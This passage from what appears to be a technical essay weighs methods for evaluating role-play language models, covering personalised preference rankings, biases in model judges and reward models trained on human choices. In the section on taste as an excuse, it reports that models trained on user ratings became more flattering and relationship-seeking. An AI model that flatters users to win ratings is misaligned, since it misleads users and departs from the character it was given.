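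Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from a written profile. The simulated participants ranked the models in the same overall order as the real participants did, but they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four models. Each real participant's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. PALATE's simulators learned from real chats and may do better, but accuracy on average doesn't show that a simulator can predict one person's taste.

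Some evidence for individual differences is hard to separate from noise. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. On average, these rankings correlated with the overall ranking at only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry, or 0.43 using Elo ratings that change after each vote. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

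But the votes covered 20 models, and users asked an average of 59 questions each, so a typical model appeared in only about six of one person's votes. If everyone had identical tastes and the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, six votes would measure each rating with an error of about 140 points. Personal rankings would then correlate with the true ranking at only about 0.6. The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 is another reason for caution, since both figures come from the same votes. Bradley–Terry without a penalty can give extreme scores to models with few votes, while an Elo rating moves by at most 32 points per vote.

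Some evidence also pointed to real differences between users. A model that used people's topics and writing style predicted their personal scores with 12% less error than the average user's scores did for Bradley–Terry, and 35% less for Elo, but Gârbacea and colleagues tested this on only 18 people. If topic matters, one person may also want different things from different character cards, such as trust that builds slowly in a romance and constant danger in a horror story.

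Grouping people gives each ranking more votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project of the research company Prolific. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once, then chose between them. The researchers fitted one statistical model to all the votes, with an overall strength for each language model and an adjustment for each group. Estimates for groups with few votes stay closer to the average, which limits the effect of noise.

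Age divided people most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. Prolific says in *HUMAINE*, a post about an earlier set of 27 models, that differences between groups weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

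HUMAINE's overall ranking weights each group by its share of the census population. Weighting matters whenever the voters differ from the users. Suppose half of a test's voters are under 35 and choose model A 70% of the time, while older voters choose it 45% of the time. Model A wins 57.5% of the votes. If only 30% of the app's users are under 35, weighting by age lowers that to 52.5%. A role-play app should base the weights on its own users, since they may differ greatly from the census population.

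More than 70% of HUMAINE's conversations were searches for information, and Petrova and colleagues say such short chats can't show whether a persona stays consistent. Age may also be a poor guide to taste in stories. If half of each age group likes a slow build and half wants conflict, the results will show no difference between age groups.

### Expert and ordinary readers

Readers trained in writing may also have different preferences from general readers, although the evidence comes from written fiction and not role-play. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading US writing programmes and three language models imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The readers were 28 people from such programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public. When the models worked from a prompt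 with examples, the odds ratios for writing quality imply that the trained readers chose the AI text about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. Pooling the two groups would hide this disagreement, and the result would depend mainly on how many readers came from each group.

The two groups' preferences became more similar after Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on each author's books. Trained readers then chose the model's text 58% of the time, and general readers chose it 70% of the time. Part of the original split therefore came from trained readers' stronger dislike of clichés and other habits in the original models' writing. An evaluator can't assume that a split found with one set of models will persist with the next.

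*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) also found differences in the reasons readers gave. Ordinary readers often praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. One ordinary reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Role-play voters could similarly mark down an accurate performance because the character is hard to read. An evaluator would need the voters' written reasons to notice this.

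"Ordinary readers" may not all want the same things either. Their chance-corrected agreement on quality was about 0.1, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the trained readers. They may have had different tastes or read less carefully, and only showing the same readers the same pairs again could reveal which.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) grouped 101 readers from five earlier studies by their preferences, without using their backgrounds. They estimated how much each reader's preferences depended on 17 features of the text, such as sentence length and changes in emotion. The readers fell into two clusters. One contained mostly ordinary readers, who gave more weight to readability and varied vocabulary, and the other mostly experts, who gave more weight to themes and emotional range. But experts and ordinary readers had mostly judged different stories in different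 studies, so some of the difference between the clusters may come from the stories. A role-play evaluator can avoid this problem by giving everyone some of the same scenes.

### Choosing what to report

A population average makes sense when the developer can release only one model. It uses every vote, so it is the most precise option, and the PRISM-X results suggest that people's shared preferences can account for most of the available improvement. The evaluator should still report the spread of individual users' win rates, because a 58% average could come from the split population in the opening example.

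Results by group are useful when the developer can act on them, for example by offering a slow-paced mode and an eventful one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) documents cases in which two groups prefer different models from the same pair. Large splits can be found with few votes. If a group picks one model 90% of the time, 50 independent votes are enough to estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points. For role-play, grouping people by what they say they want from a story probably makes more sense than grouping them by age. If the groups are based on the votes, the evaluator should use half of each person's votes to assign that person to a group and the other half to compare the models.

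A profile for each user suits an app that can choose a model or style for each person. It can also find tastes that don't follow any obvious grouping of users. However, it needs many ratings, and its accuracy so far is modest. Averaging over many replies reduces individual errors, but not the bias of a rubric that always overvalues initiative. Participants in PRISM-X were also much more comfortable with personalisation based on ratings and stated preferences than on inferred tastes, so an app should ask people what they like before inferring it from their chats.

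The fourth option is to apply one minimum standard to everyone and use individual taste only to choose among the models that meet it. In Maren's scene, reply D fails for every user, and a personal profile then helps choose among A, B and C. PALATE's results fit this approach, since the five volunteers had different favourites but the same bottom three. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) found a similar pattern in written fiction. Readers broadly agreed on the quality of particular passages, but the two readers of each excerpt preferred the same translation in only 6 of 15 books.

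### When taste becomes an excuse

The main objection to personal scoring is that it can excuse poor work. If every reply is good for somebody, a developer can blame any bad result on testing with the wrong audience. A developer who searches through enough groups will also find a flattering result by luck. A model exactly as good as its rival has about a 40% chance of appearing significantly better in at least one of 20 independent groups. The evaluator should therefore name the groups before seeing the votes and report all of them.

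Personal scores can also reward replies that please the user at the expense of the story. In PRISM-X, both models trained on people's ratings became more flattering and more eager to form a relationship, and participants tended to rate conversations with these traits higher. If Maren admired everything the newcomer said, a user who enjoys praise might score her highly, but she would no longer match her character card.

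A lenient user can give even weak models high scores. Volunteer 1 gave DeepSeek V4 Flash an average of 4.74 in the original chats, while volunteer 4 gave it 3.68. In the main test, volunteer 1's 12th-ranked model scored 3.95, higher than volunteer 4's best model. Personal scores should therefore be compared only within one person's results.

Some evidence suggests that personalisation need not lower general quality. *PREFINE* (2025) wrote stories using a rubric for each reader, and a model judge scored them for general quality on a ten-point scale. They averaged 0.30 points below stories revised without personal information. The 95% interval ran from 0.93 points worse to 0.32 better, so the result is consistent with no loss or a noticeable one.

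The minimum standard is the best protection, but it can conflict with users' tastes. If volunteer 1 enjoys a character who takes over, a strict rule against acting for the user might exclude that person's favourite model. The developer could let users switch off that rule while keeping it in the default standard. Rules against contradicting the card or mixing up characters should stay on for everyone. The model identified as a user's favourite in their profile should also have to beat the correct but dull anchor in that user's blind votes, to show that the user likes it rather than just doesn't mind it.

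## Using a language model as the judge

In the test planned earlier, readers need 78 hours to compare two role-play models on 100 pairs of extracts. A model judge can make the same comparisons cheaply in minutes, so most role-play benchmarks use one. This helps only if the judge picks the replies that readers would pick.

### What the judge reads and writes

The prompt for judging one reply usually contains the character card, the conversation so far, the reply and a rubric. It should leave out the name of the model that wrote the reply and anything else the user wouldn't see. *MEMROLE* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained role-play models to reason about a character's memories before replying. It removed this reasoning before evaluation, so the judge scored only the visible replies.

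A judge asked for many scores at once may not score each quality independently. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) first asked a judge to rate short stories on 11 qualities in one prompt. The scores tended to rise and fall together, which hid the difference between a smooth but derivative story and a rough but inventive one. The researchers then switched to a separate prompt for each quality.

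A judge may report a violation when it checks one rule alone but miss it when the same rule is part of a longer list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, and it happened more often as the list grew. Clearer rules and further training of the judge reliably helped, but prompting for structured reasoning did not. For Maren's scenes, the judge should therefore check "acts for the user" and "contradicts the card" in separate prompts, even though this costs more.

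The judge can score each reply or compare two. Scores often cluster near the top of the scale. Tutone's judge gave all 100 machine-written stories a perfect 5 on six of the 11 qualities, including creativity, so its scores on those qualities couldn't be used to rank the stories. A comparison makes the judge choose between two good replies, but the result may depend on which one comes first.

Many prompts also require an explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. Gusev's judges write an explanation with quotations from the conversation and then score every turn. Tutone and colleagues used an output format that puts the score first, so the model explains a score it has already given.

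Having the judge explain before choosing doesn't always help, though. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare 30 pairs of short stories, first with a plain prompt and then with instructions to record its evidence before choosing. When they reversed the order of the stories, the judge gave the same verdict on writing quality in 83% of pairs with the plain prompt and 80% with the evidence-first prompt, a difference of one pair.

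Averaging the scores of several judges has better support. Gusev compared judges' scores with the average ratings of five people on 250 English role-play conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the human ratings and GPT-4o's had 0.52, while the average of the two had 0.60. More complicated ways of combining the scores did no better. *EigenBench* (2025), a test of models' values, gives more weight to judges that themselves behave in line with the values being tested. A role-play version would give more weight to good writers, but a model can write well and still judge badly. Averaging also cancels only the errors that judges make independently, so it won't help if they all overrate polished prose.

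### Order, authorship and taste

Suppose a judge compares Maren's reply C, about the quiet after somebody stops shouting, with her dull advice to wait until morning. If it picks whichever reply comes first, it is showing position bias, and its verdict doesn't reflect the quality of the writing.

*RP-Bench* ran 168 comparisons twice, swapping the order of the two replies the second time, and the winner changed in 64% of them. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict only half the time, so position must have mattered more than content in many of these pairs. The standard remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, count a win only if the same reply wins twice, and treat all other pairs as ties. That would leave a winner in only about 60 of the 168 pairs.

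Position bias varies between judges and tasks, so an evaluator has to measure it for each combination of the two. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, includes a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when the options change order or the wording changes. The results could help an evaluator choose a judge.

Length can also distort scores. On Gusev's English leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus initially beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4.71 to 4.65, but its replies were about two and a half times as long. Gusev's penalty for long replies lowered Opus's score to 4.56 and put it behind Sonnet. The penalty helps if the judge was rewarding length for its own sake, but it is unfair if readers enjoyed the longer replies.

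Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. It is hard to measure because the judge's own text may be better. *Manipulating Self Preference in LLMs* therefore uses the term "disproportionate self-preference" only for a bias that leads a judge to choose weaker answers because it wrote them. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

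In role-play, a judge's bias towards its own outputs may be small. Li and colleagues had three judges score the same conversations from five models, one of which, Claude 4.6 Opus, was also a judge. Claude's lead over the average of the other four models was 19.3 points out of 100 by its own scores, 18.7 by GPT-5.5's and 20.2 by DeepSeek V3.2's, so it didn't favour itself noticeably more than the other judges did.

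A judge can also favour machine writing in general. Tutone and colleagues collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, and had 115 people rate them without knowing who wrote what. On a five-point scale for creativity, people gave the human stories 3.16 and the machine stories 3.27, a difference too small to show a clear preference. They clearly preferred the machine stories on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, preferred the machine stories on all 11, including surprise, for which people rated the human stories slightly higher on average.

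Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. A preference for the smooth style that many models share would explain it better. Translation could also explain part of the result. The readers could choose English or Italian, and 91% of them were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, which may have smoothed out clumsy sentences. If the judge read the English originals, part of its preference could be a reaction to rougher writing. The result comes from written fiction and a single judge, so it doesn't prove that role-play judges have the same bias, but it is a reason to test them for it.

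A judge's trained personality can affect its scores too. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that models trained to have different characters gave the same stories different scores. The judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. Two judges from different families may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to which model wrote the text.

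### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

A judge must be able to tell Maren from similar characters to decide whether a line sounds like her. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with dialogue written by people. The judge reads two turns, is told who speaks first, and must choose the second speaker from four or five described roles. When the dialogue comes from a novel or script, the wrong options are the characters whose profiles are most similar to the correct speaker's.

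The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Most models scored between 40% and 60%. Extra training on role-play data didn't help and sometimes hurt, while models trained to reason did better.

These results understate how well the judges would do in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues cut more than 110,000 examples to about 28,600 by discarding every one in which the model Qwen-max put more than 50% confidence on the right answer. The remaining examples were therefore hard for at least one model, but there was no similar filter for difficulty to people. Several models almost always had the right speaker among their top two choices. A role-play judge also knows who is speaking and sees far more than two turns, and the models tested are from 2025.

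The method is still useful for checking a current judge. An evaluator can take lines that skilled writers wrote for Maren and three similar characters, remove the names, and ask the judge and a few readers to match each line to its character card. If the readers can do this and the judge can't, the judge's scores for character voice aren't very reliable.

### Why some studies find good agreement and others don't

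The published figures range from excellent to no better than guessing. The fourth and fifth rows of this table are about written fiction, and the rest are about role-play.

| Study | What people and the judge assessed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Replies from six models | 89% of cases; correlation 0.81 |
| Gusev | Conversations from more than 13 models | Correlation 0.60 |
| *RP-Bench* | 20 models, ranked by votes on whole dialogues | Correlation 0.50 |
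| Singh and colleagues, scores | 100 stories by six models | Correlations from 0.44 to 0.63 |
| Singh and colleagues, choices | Two versions of a story by the same model | 40% on quality, 63% on instructions |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two replies by one model in the same session, with a general rubric | About 50%, the same as guessing |

Agreement is high when the judge compares different models and low when it compares two texts by the same model. This is partly because two texts by the same model tend to be closer in quality, so random error in the judge's scores is more likely to reverse their order. Suppose a judge's score equals a reply's quality, as readers see it, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge picks the better of two replies 92% of the time when they differ by 2 points, but only 57% of the time when they differ by 0.25 points.

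Li and colleagues tested six models that differed widely in quality. Twenty people who knew role-play well rated replies without seeing the models' names, and the average ratings ranged from 4.57 out of 10 for Qwen3-8B to 7.02 for MemRole-32B. The GPT-5.5 judge ranked the models in the same order as the people did, which suggests that a judge can identify a clearly weaker model.

Li and colleagues probably compared broad categories, such as good and bad, when they found 89% agreement between people and the judge. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.77. Since kappa equals (agreement − chance)/(1 − chance), chance agreement must have been just over half. It would normally be much lower if people and the judge had each chosen freely among ten scores. A judge could agree with people this often on broad categories without being able to choose between Maren's replies A and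 C.

People and the language model judges disagreed about two closely matched models. People gave HER-RL, an earlier role-play model, an average of 6.78 and MemRole-8B 6.34, and HER-RL also won more of its direct comparisons. GPT-5.5 scored the two almost identically, while Claude 4.6 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 put MemRole-8B ahead by 0.7 and 1.8 points out of 100. The language models scored a larger set of conversations than the people did, which may explain some of the difference, but a developer relying on either Claude or DeepSeek would have chosen the model that people rated lower.

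Gusev's model judges matched people better on entertainment (0.65) than on staying in character (0.46), so such judges aren't limited to finding mistakes. But the conversations came from many models of very different ability, and a weak model from 2024 can be both boring and easy to recognise. His description of the ratings also doesn't mention hiding the models' names. If raters knew them, a model's reputation could have influenced their scores.

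His fluency scores show that judges' ratings track people's less closely when the models differ little in quality. The judges' correlation with people was 0.53 in Russian but only 0.25 in English. Most of the models already wrote excellent English, so there was little difference to detect, while many still struggled with Russian. The raters were also native Russian speakers, so they may have missed subtle errors in English. As role-play models improve, the correlation could also fall for other qualities that judges now measure well.

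With only 20 models, the true value behind the correlation of 0.50 on *RP-Bench* could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The figure also depends heavily on three Claude models. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, put all three at or near the top, and voters ranked them first, second and sixth. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.22, which could easily be chance, so the judge's ranking of the other 17 models has little support. This isn't evidence of self-preference, since voters liked the Claude models too.

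*RP-Bench* also reports correlations from −0.31 to −0.07 between its judges' methods and votes on single messages, but those ratings are too noisy to show whether judges and voters disagree.

Singh and colleagues had each of six models write stories from the same instructions, given either all at once or over several turns. A language model judge and one person each compared the two versions of 30 stories. The person didn't know which version was which and could call a tie. The judge agreed with the person on 19 of the 30 pairs for following instructions and 12 for writing quality. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats opposite verdicts as worse than near misses, was 0.54 for instructions and 0.08 for quality.

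The judge agreed with people more often on instructions (63%) than on quality (40%), which fits the idea that judges recognise mistakes more easily than merit. But 30 pairs are very few, and the 95% intervals are wide, at about 46% to 78% for instructions and 25% to 58% for quality. Only one person rated each pair, so we can't tell how often a second person would have agreed with the first. The judge's verdicts were quite stable when the order changed, which shows that a consistent judge can still disagree with readers.

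In the separate study of scores, three people rated each of 100 stories and barely agreed with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft. The judges' scores still correlated fairly well with the people's averages, because averaging removes some of the individual noise. For structure, where alpha was 0.20, the correlation was 0.63. Even a judge that perfectly predicted what the three raters had in common would reach only about 0.65. This limit is approximate, because alpha also falls when one rater is merely stricter than the others, but a modest correlation may be close to the best any judge could achieve.

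### Checking a judge before relying on it

The evaluator should collect human choices before writing the judge's prompt. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to adjust the prompt until the judge's verdicts look reasonable, then treat that as evidence that they are right. A useful test set has 200 pairs of replies from the models that the judge will compare. In 100 pairs, one reply has a serious fault, and in the other 100, both replies meet the minimum standard, as in WritingPreferenceBench, so the choice depends only on merit. Three readers choose the better reply in each pair without seeing the models' names. The evaluator can use half of the pairs to improve the prompt and must keep the other half for the final check.

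The judge compares each pair of replies twice, once in each order. If the winner changes, the result is a tie and counts as half a match with the readers' choice. A judge that always picks the first reply therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing.

A judge's agreement with readers should be reported separately for faults and for merit. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs contain a serious fault, and a judge agrees with readers on 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. Its overall agreement is 86%, even though it can't tell a good reply from a dull one. The merit pairs should include both anchors, the correct but dull replies and the human-written ones. If the judge consistently prefers the models' replies to the human-written ones and readers don't, it probably has the bias that Tutone and colleagues found in fiction. It also helps to count how often the judge and the readers each choose the longer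 reply.

The evaluator next compares the judge with human readers. For each of the three readers, the evaluator takes the pairs on which the other two agree and checks how often that reader and the judge each make the same choice. If readers match 68% of the time, a judge that matches 66% is about as useful as one more reader, and one that matches 52% is close to guessing. With 50 held-out merit pairs, the margin of error on each percentage is about 13 points, so the evaluator needs more pairs if the judge's result falls between those two.

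A judge that is reliable only at finding faults can still screen out replies that fall below the minimum standard, which will save people a lot of reading. People should then decide which of the remaining replies are better.

An evaluation should use at least three judges from different companies, preferably ones whose models aren't in the comparison. None of the judges should have helped train the models they score. GPT-5.5 wrote the list of weaknesses that guided the training of the MemRole models and then served as their main judge, so it was useful to have scores from two other judges. The evaluator should report each judge's winner as well as the average. When the judges disagree, as they did about HER-RL and MemRole-8B, readers should decide which model is better.

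The evaluator has to repeat the check for each new role-play model, because a judge may overrate a style that was absent from the earlier pairs. The old agreement figures also become less useful for predicting whether the judge can separate the new model from the current best as the two get closer in quality. About 100 new pairs from those two models, with readers choosing first, will show whether it can. When the judge changes, the evaluator can run the new one on the saved pairs without asking anyone to read them again.

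## Training a reward model to recognise more than errors

A prompt can only partly change the standards a model judge applies. A reward model is trained on readers' choices, so it could learn what those readers enjoy. But it learns whatever distinguishes the chosen replies from the rejected ones, and that may be little more than the mistakes in the rejected replies.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

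To build a standard reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. The model reads the character card, the conversation and one reply, and the number is its score for that reply. In training, it scores the chosen and rejected replies separately. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a reader would pick the chosen reply. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

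loss = −ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Here *r* is a reply's score and σ is the logistic function. Suppose a reader prefers Maren's reply C over her dull advice to wait until morning, and the model scores C 1.2 and the dull reply 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 69% and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17. After each batch of pairs, the training program adjusts the model slightly to lower the loss.

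A reward model trained this way learns to recognise faults more readily than merit. Suppose 95% of readers prefer reply A to the faulty reply D, but only 60% prefer C to A. An untrained model that gives each reply in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.69. If it learns to predict readers' choices as well as possible, its average loss falls to 0.20 on pairs like A and D, but only to 0.67 on pairs like C and A. Learning to predict a pair with a clear fault can therefore reduce the loss about 25 times as much as learning to predict a close comparison. Once the model ranks faulty replies correctly by a wide margin, those pairs have little further effect, and the close comparisons can have more influence, but only if the data contain enough of them.

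A generative reward model keeps its ability to write. It usually reads both replies, writes a comparison and then picks the better one. Developers train it by rewarding verdicts that match the readers' choices. Writing the comparison takes more computing time, but it gives a person reasoning to check, which a bare score does not.

### When neither text has an obvious error

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can recognise good writing when there are no mistakes to find. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, first appeared in October 2025 and has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from poems and stories to product reviews.

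Two creative-writing instructors drafted the tasks, and 20 language models wrote five texts for each one. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammar errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to do the task. Eleven trained annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. A pair of texts stayed in the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't very different.

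The table shows how often each reward model gave the preferred text the higher score or picked it.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
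| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models reach about 95% on the objective tasks in RewardBench, a general benchmark that tests heavily for factual and safety errors. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors.

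That may be right, but the comparison doesn't prove it. RewardBench uses different tasks and texts, so the absence of errors isn't the only difference. A fairer test would give the same models pairs with and without errors, all drawn from the same tasks. The texts with errors could have come from the 15% that the filter removed. Also, AceMath was designed to grade mathematics, so its failure on poetry reveals little about general-purpose reward models.

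The pairs are also not perfectly matched. The rejected Chinese texts have a median score of 1, and the scoring guide allows a text with that score to have awkward wording or even be in the wrong language. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words, compared with 840 for the rejected ones. A preference for longer texts would probably help a model on this test, so length may have contributed to the models' high scores but is unlikely to explain the low ones.

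The results table also appears to contain a copying error. In English, AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have the same scores in seven of the eight genres and the same average. Leaving out either row would raise the average for standard models only to about 53.5%, so the main result doesn't depend on either one.

The claim about generative models is much weaker. Ying and colleagues say that such models reach 81.8%, but this is the score of the best of three models in its better language. The three average about 65% across both languages, which is 12 points above the standard models rather than 29. Two of the generative models are the same size and both reason before answering, yet their English scores differ by 25 points. The standard RM-Mistral-7B also matched the 14-billion-parameter generative model in English.

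The benchmark provides little evidence about any single genre, including role-play. On Chinese poetry, one standard model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%, which Ying and colleagues treat as a sign of unstable preferences. But these percentages imply that the models judged only 11 pairs and got two and nine right. A model that guessed would get two or fewer, or nine or more, right about once in 15 attempts. Role-play seems to have about 29 English pairs and 13 Chinese ones, so the benchmark mainly provides evidence about other kinds of writing.

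Newer judges have done only a little better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge setups on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench as part of LongJudgeBench, a test of judges on long texts. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64% and averaged 58%. Giving the judges a rubric did not change the average.

Their order test suggests that an evaluator could use a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the pairs on which its verdict stays the same when the texts swap places, and leave the rest to readers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict in 62% of pairs. Its accuracy of 58% counts each of these as half right, so it must have been right about 72% of the time when its verdict was stable. Kimi-K2.6 changed its verdict in only 11% of pairs, but its stable verdicts were right about 57% of the time.

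### What better training pairs can do

Standard reward models can learn to recognise more than errors if the training pairs differ in merit. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt, and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. The preferred story had to be the one posted later, so that extra time online couldn't explain its lead. They also removed pairs until the preferred story was the longer one about half the time.

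The researchers read 50 of the pairs. The losing stories usually had sound grammar and a coherent plot, but many felt dry, while the winners often had a twist or a good joke. After training on 43,827 such pairs, a standard reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred story 78% of the time on newer stories. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time.

More data did not make up for less careful pairing. Fein and colleagues also trained a small model on 1.03 million pairs without balancing their lengths. Its accuracy levelled off at 70%, and it usually preferred the longer story.

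However, the reward model did not match its 78% on other writing. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model scored them. When people compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, they chose the highest-scoring one only 56.4% of the time. The reward model scored between 47% and 54% on four other tests of writing preferences and 67% on a fifth. It seems to have learned what Reddit users like about one another's stories, which only partly matches what other readers like about machine-written text.

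Developers can now use far larger collections of judgments. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces a dataset of 317 million preference judgments on 2.8 million texts, covering 42 tasks and including decisions by editors, juries and voters. Unlike a prize jury, however, role-play users read a reply in the middle of a story they are helping to write.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryReward, a reward model for stories. In the paper's test, a model picks the preferred story from four, so guessing would score 25%. The better version of StoryReward scored 75.0%, ahead of the best existing model, GPT-4o, at 66.3%. GPT-4o did better when the stories differed mainly in fluency (73.3%) than when they differed mainly in creativity (63.7%), while StoryReward did slightly better on creativity than on fluency.

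Some of StoryReward's training pairs still teach it to find faults. In about 30,000 of its roughly 100,000 pairs, the chosen story is human-written and the rejected one is a model's rewrite with a deliberately damaged ending, tone or logic. These pairs may also teach it to recognise human writing. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did worse on test items where the preferred story was human-written and the others came from models, while StoryReward did better. But a model could get all of those items right just by detecting which story a person wrote.

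Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem by using stories from a single model, so StoryReward couldn't have won by recognising the writer. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. Each reward model then picked one story from every set. StoryReward's pick ranked below a rival's in fewer than 30% of comparisons.

### Reward models for role-play

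*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on role-play. RoleRMBench covers seven abilities: developing the story, changing scenes, staying in character, following instructions, safety, coherence over many turns, and attractiveness, which here means keeping the user interested. Each item has two replies to the same conversation, and a model is correct if it picks the one human annotators preferred.

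| Model | Following instructions | Staying in character | Attractiveness | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 76.0% | 67.6% | 75.0% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 66.0% | 67.6% | 77.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 | 82.0% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| RoleRM | 94.0% | 80.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |

GPT-5's results as a prompted judge fit the idea that models recognise broken rules more easily than merit, but Skywork's show the opposite. InternLM2-20B was the best open reward model apart from RoleRM. Across the 17 open reward models compared, average accuracy was 63% for following instructions, 61% for attractiveness and 57% for staying in character. A character's consistency is closer to a matter of fact than attractiveness is, yet these models judged it less accurately. They may be poor at comparing a reply with a long character description, which would make them miss faults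 as well as merit.

The scores for single abilities are imprecise. The percentages imply that each score is based on only 50 to 71 pairs, so GPT-5's gap of nearly 20 points has a margin of error of about 16 points.

A reward model chosen for its results on one test may also judge another kind of text poorly. On StoryAlign's test, InternLM2-20B picked the preferred story 21.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The stories are longer and more complete than role-play replies, and the labels come largely from four language models' votes, which people then checked.

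RoleRM, which Ding and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B, leads the other open models by almost 18 points. They trained it on about 205,000 pairs taken from annotators' rankings of five replies, plus other role-play and general preference data. But the training data resemble the test. About 50,000 of the extra samples come from the same four role-play datasets as the test, although Ding and colleagues kept the training and test portions separate. The annotators also ranked the training replies by the seven abilities in the test.

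How Ding and colleagues made the test pairs may matter even more. The preferred replies are lines from novels and scripts that DeepSeek-V3.1 reworded, and the same model wrote many of the rejected replies from scratch. The researchers also made some of RoleRM's training pairs by adding generated alternatives to human dialogue. RoleRM may therefore have learned to tell a reworded human line from a machine-written one, which would raise its score on this test without helping it choose between two replies from a role-play model.

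Familiar data can't fully explain RoleRM's lead, because CharacterRM, an older reward model from the creators of one of the four datasets, scored only 61.1%. RoleRM probably learned something useful about role-play from its larger set of human rankings. Researchers could test how much by asking readers who have never seen the annotation guidelines to choose between replies from role-play models that RoleRM didn't encounter in training. If RoleRM's choices still matched the readers' far more often than InternLM2-20B's did, its lead would reflect a real advantage in judging role-play.

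The benchmark also contains mostly clear cases. In one batch of 1,000 candidate pairs, an automatic filter kept 713, and human reviewers kept 172 of those. Users will often see replies much closer in quality, and RoleRM's accuracy on those is probably lower than 88%.

### Does it help to explain the choice?

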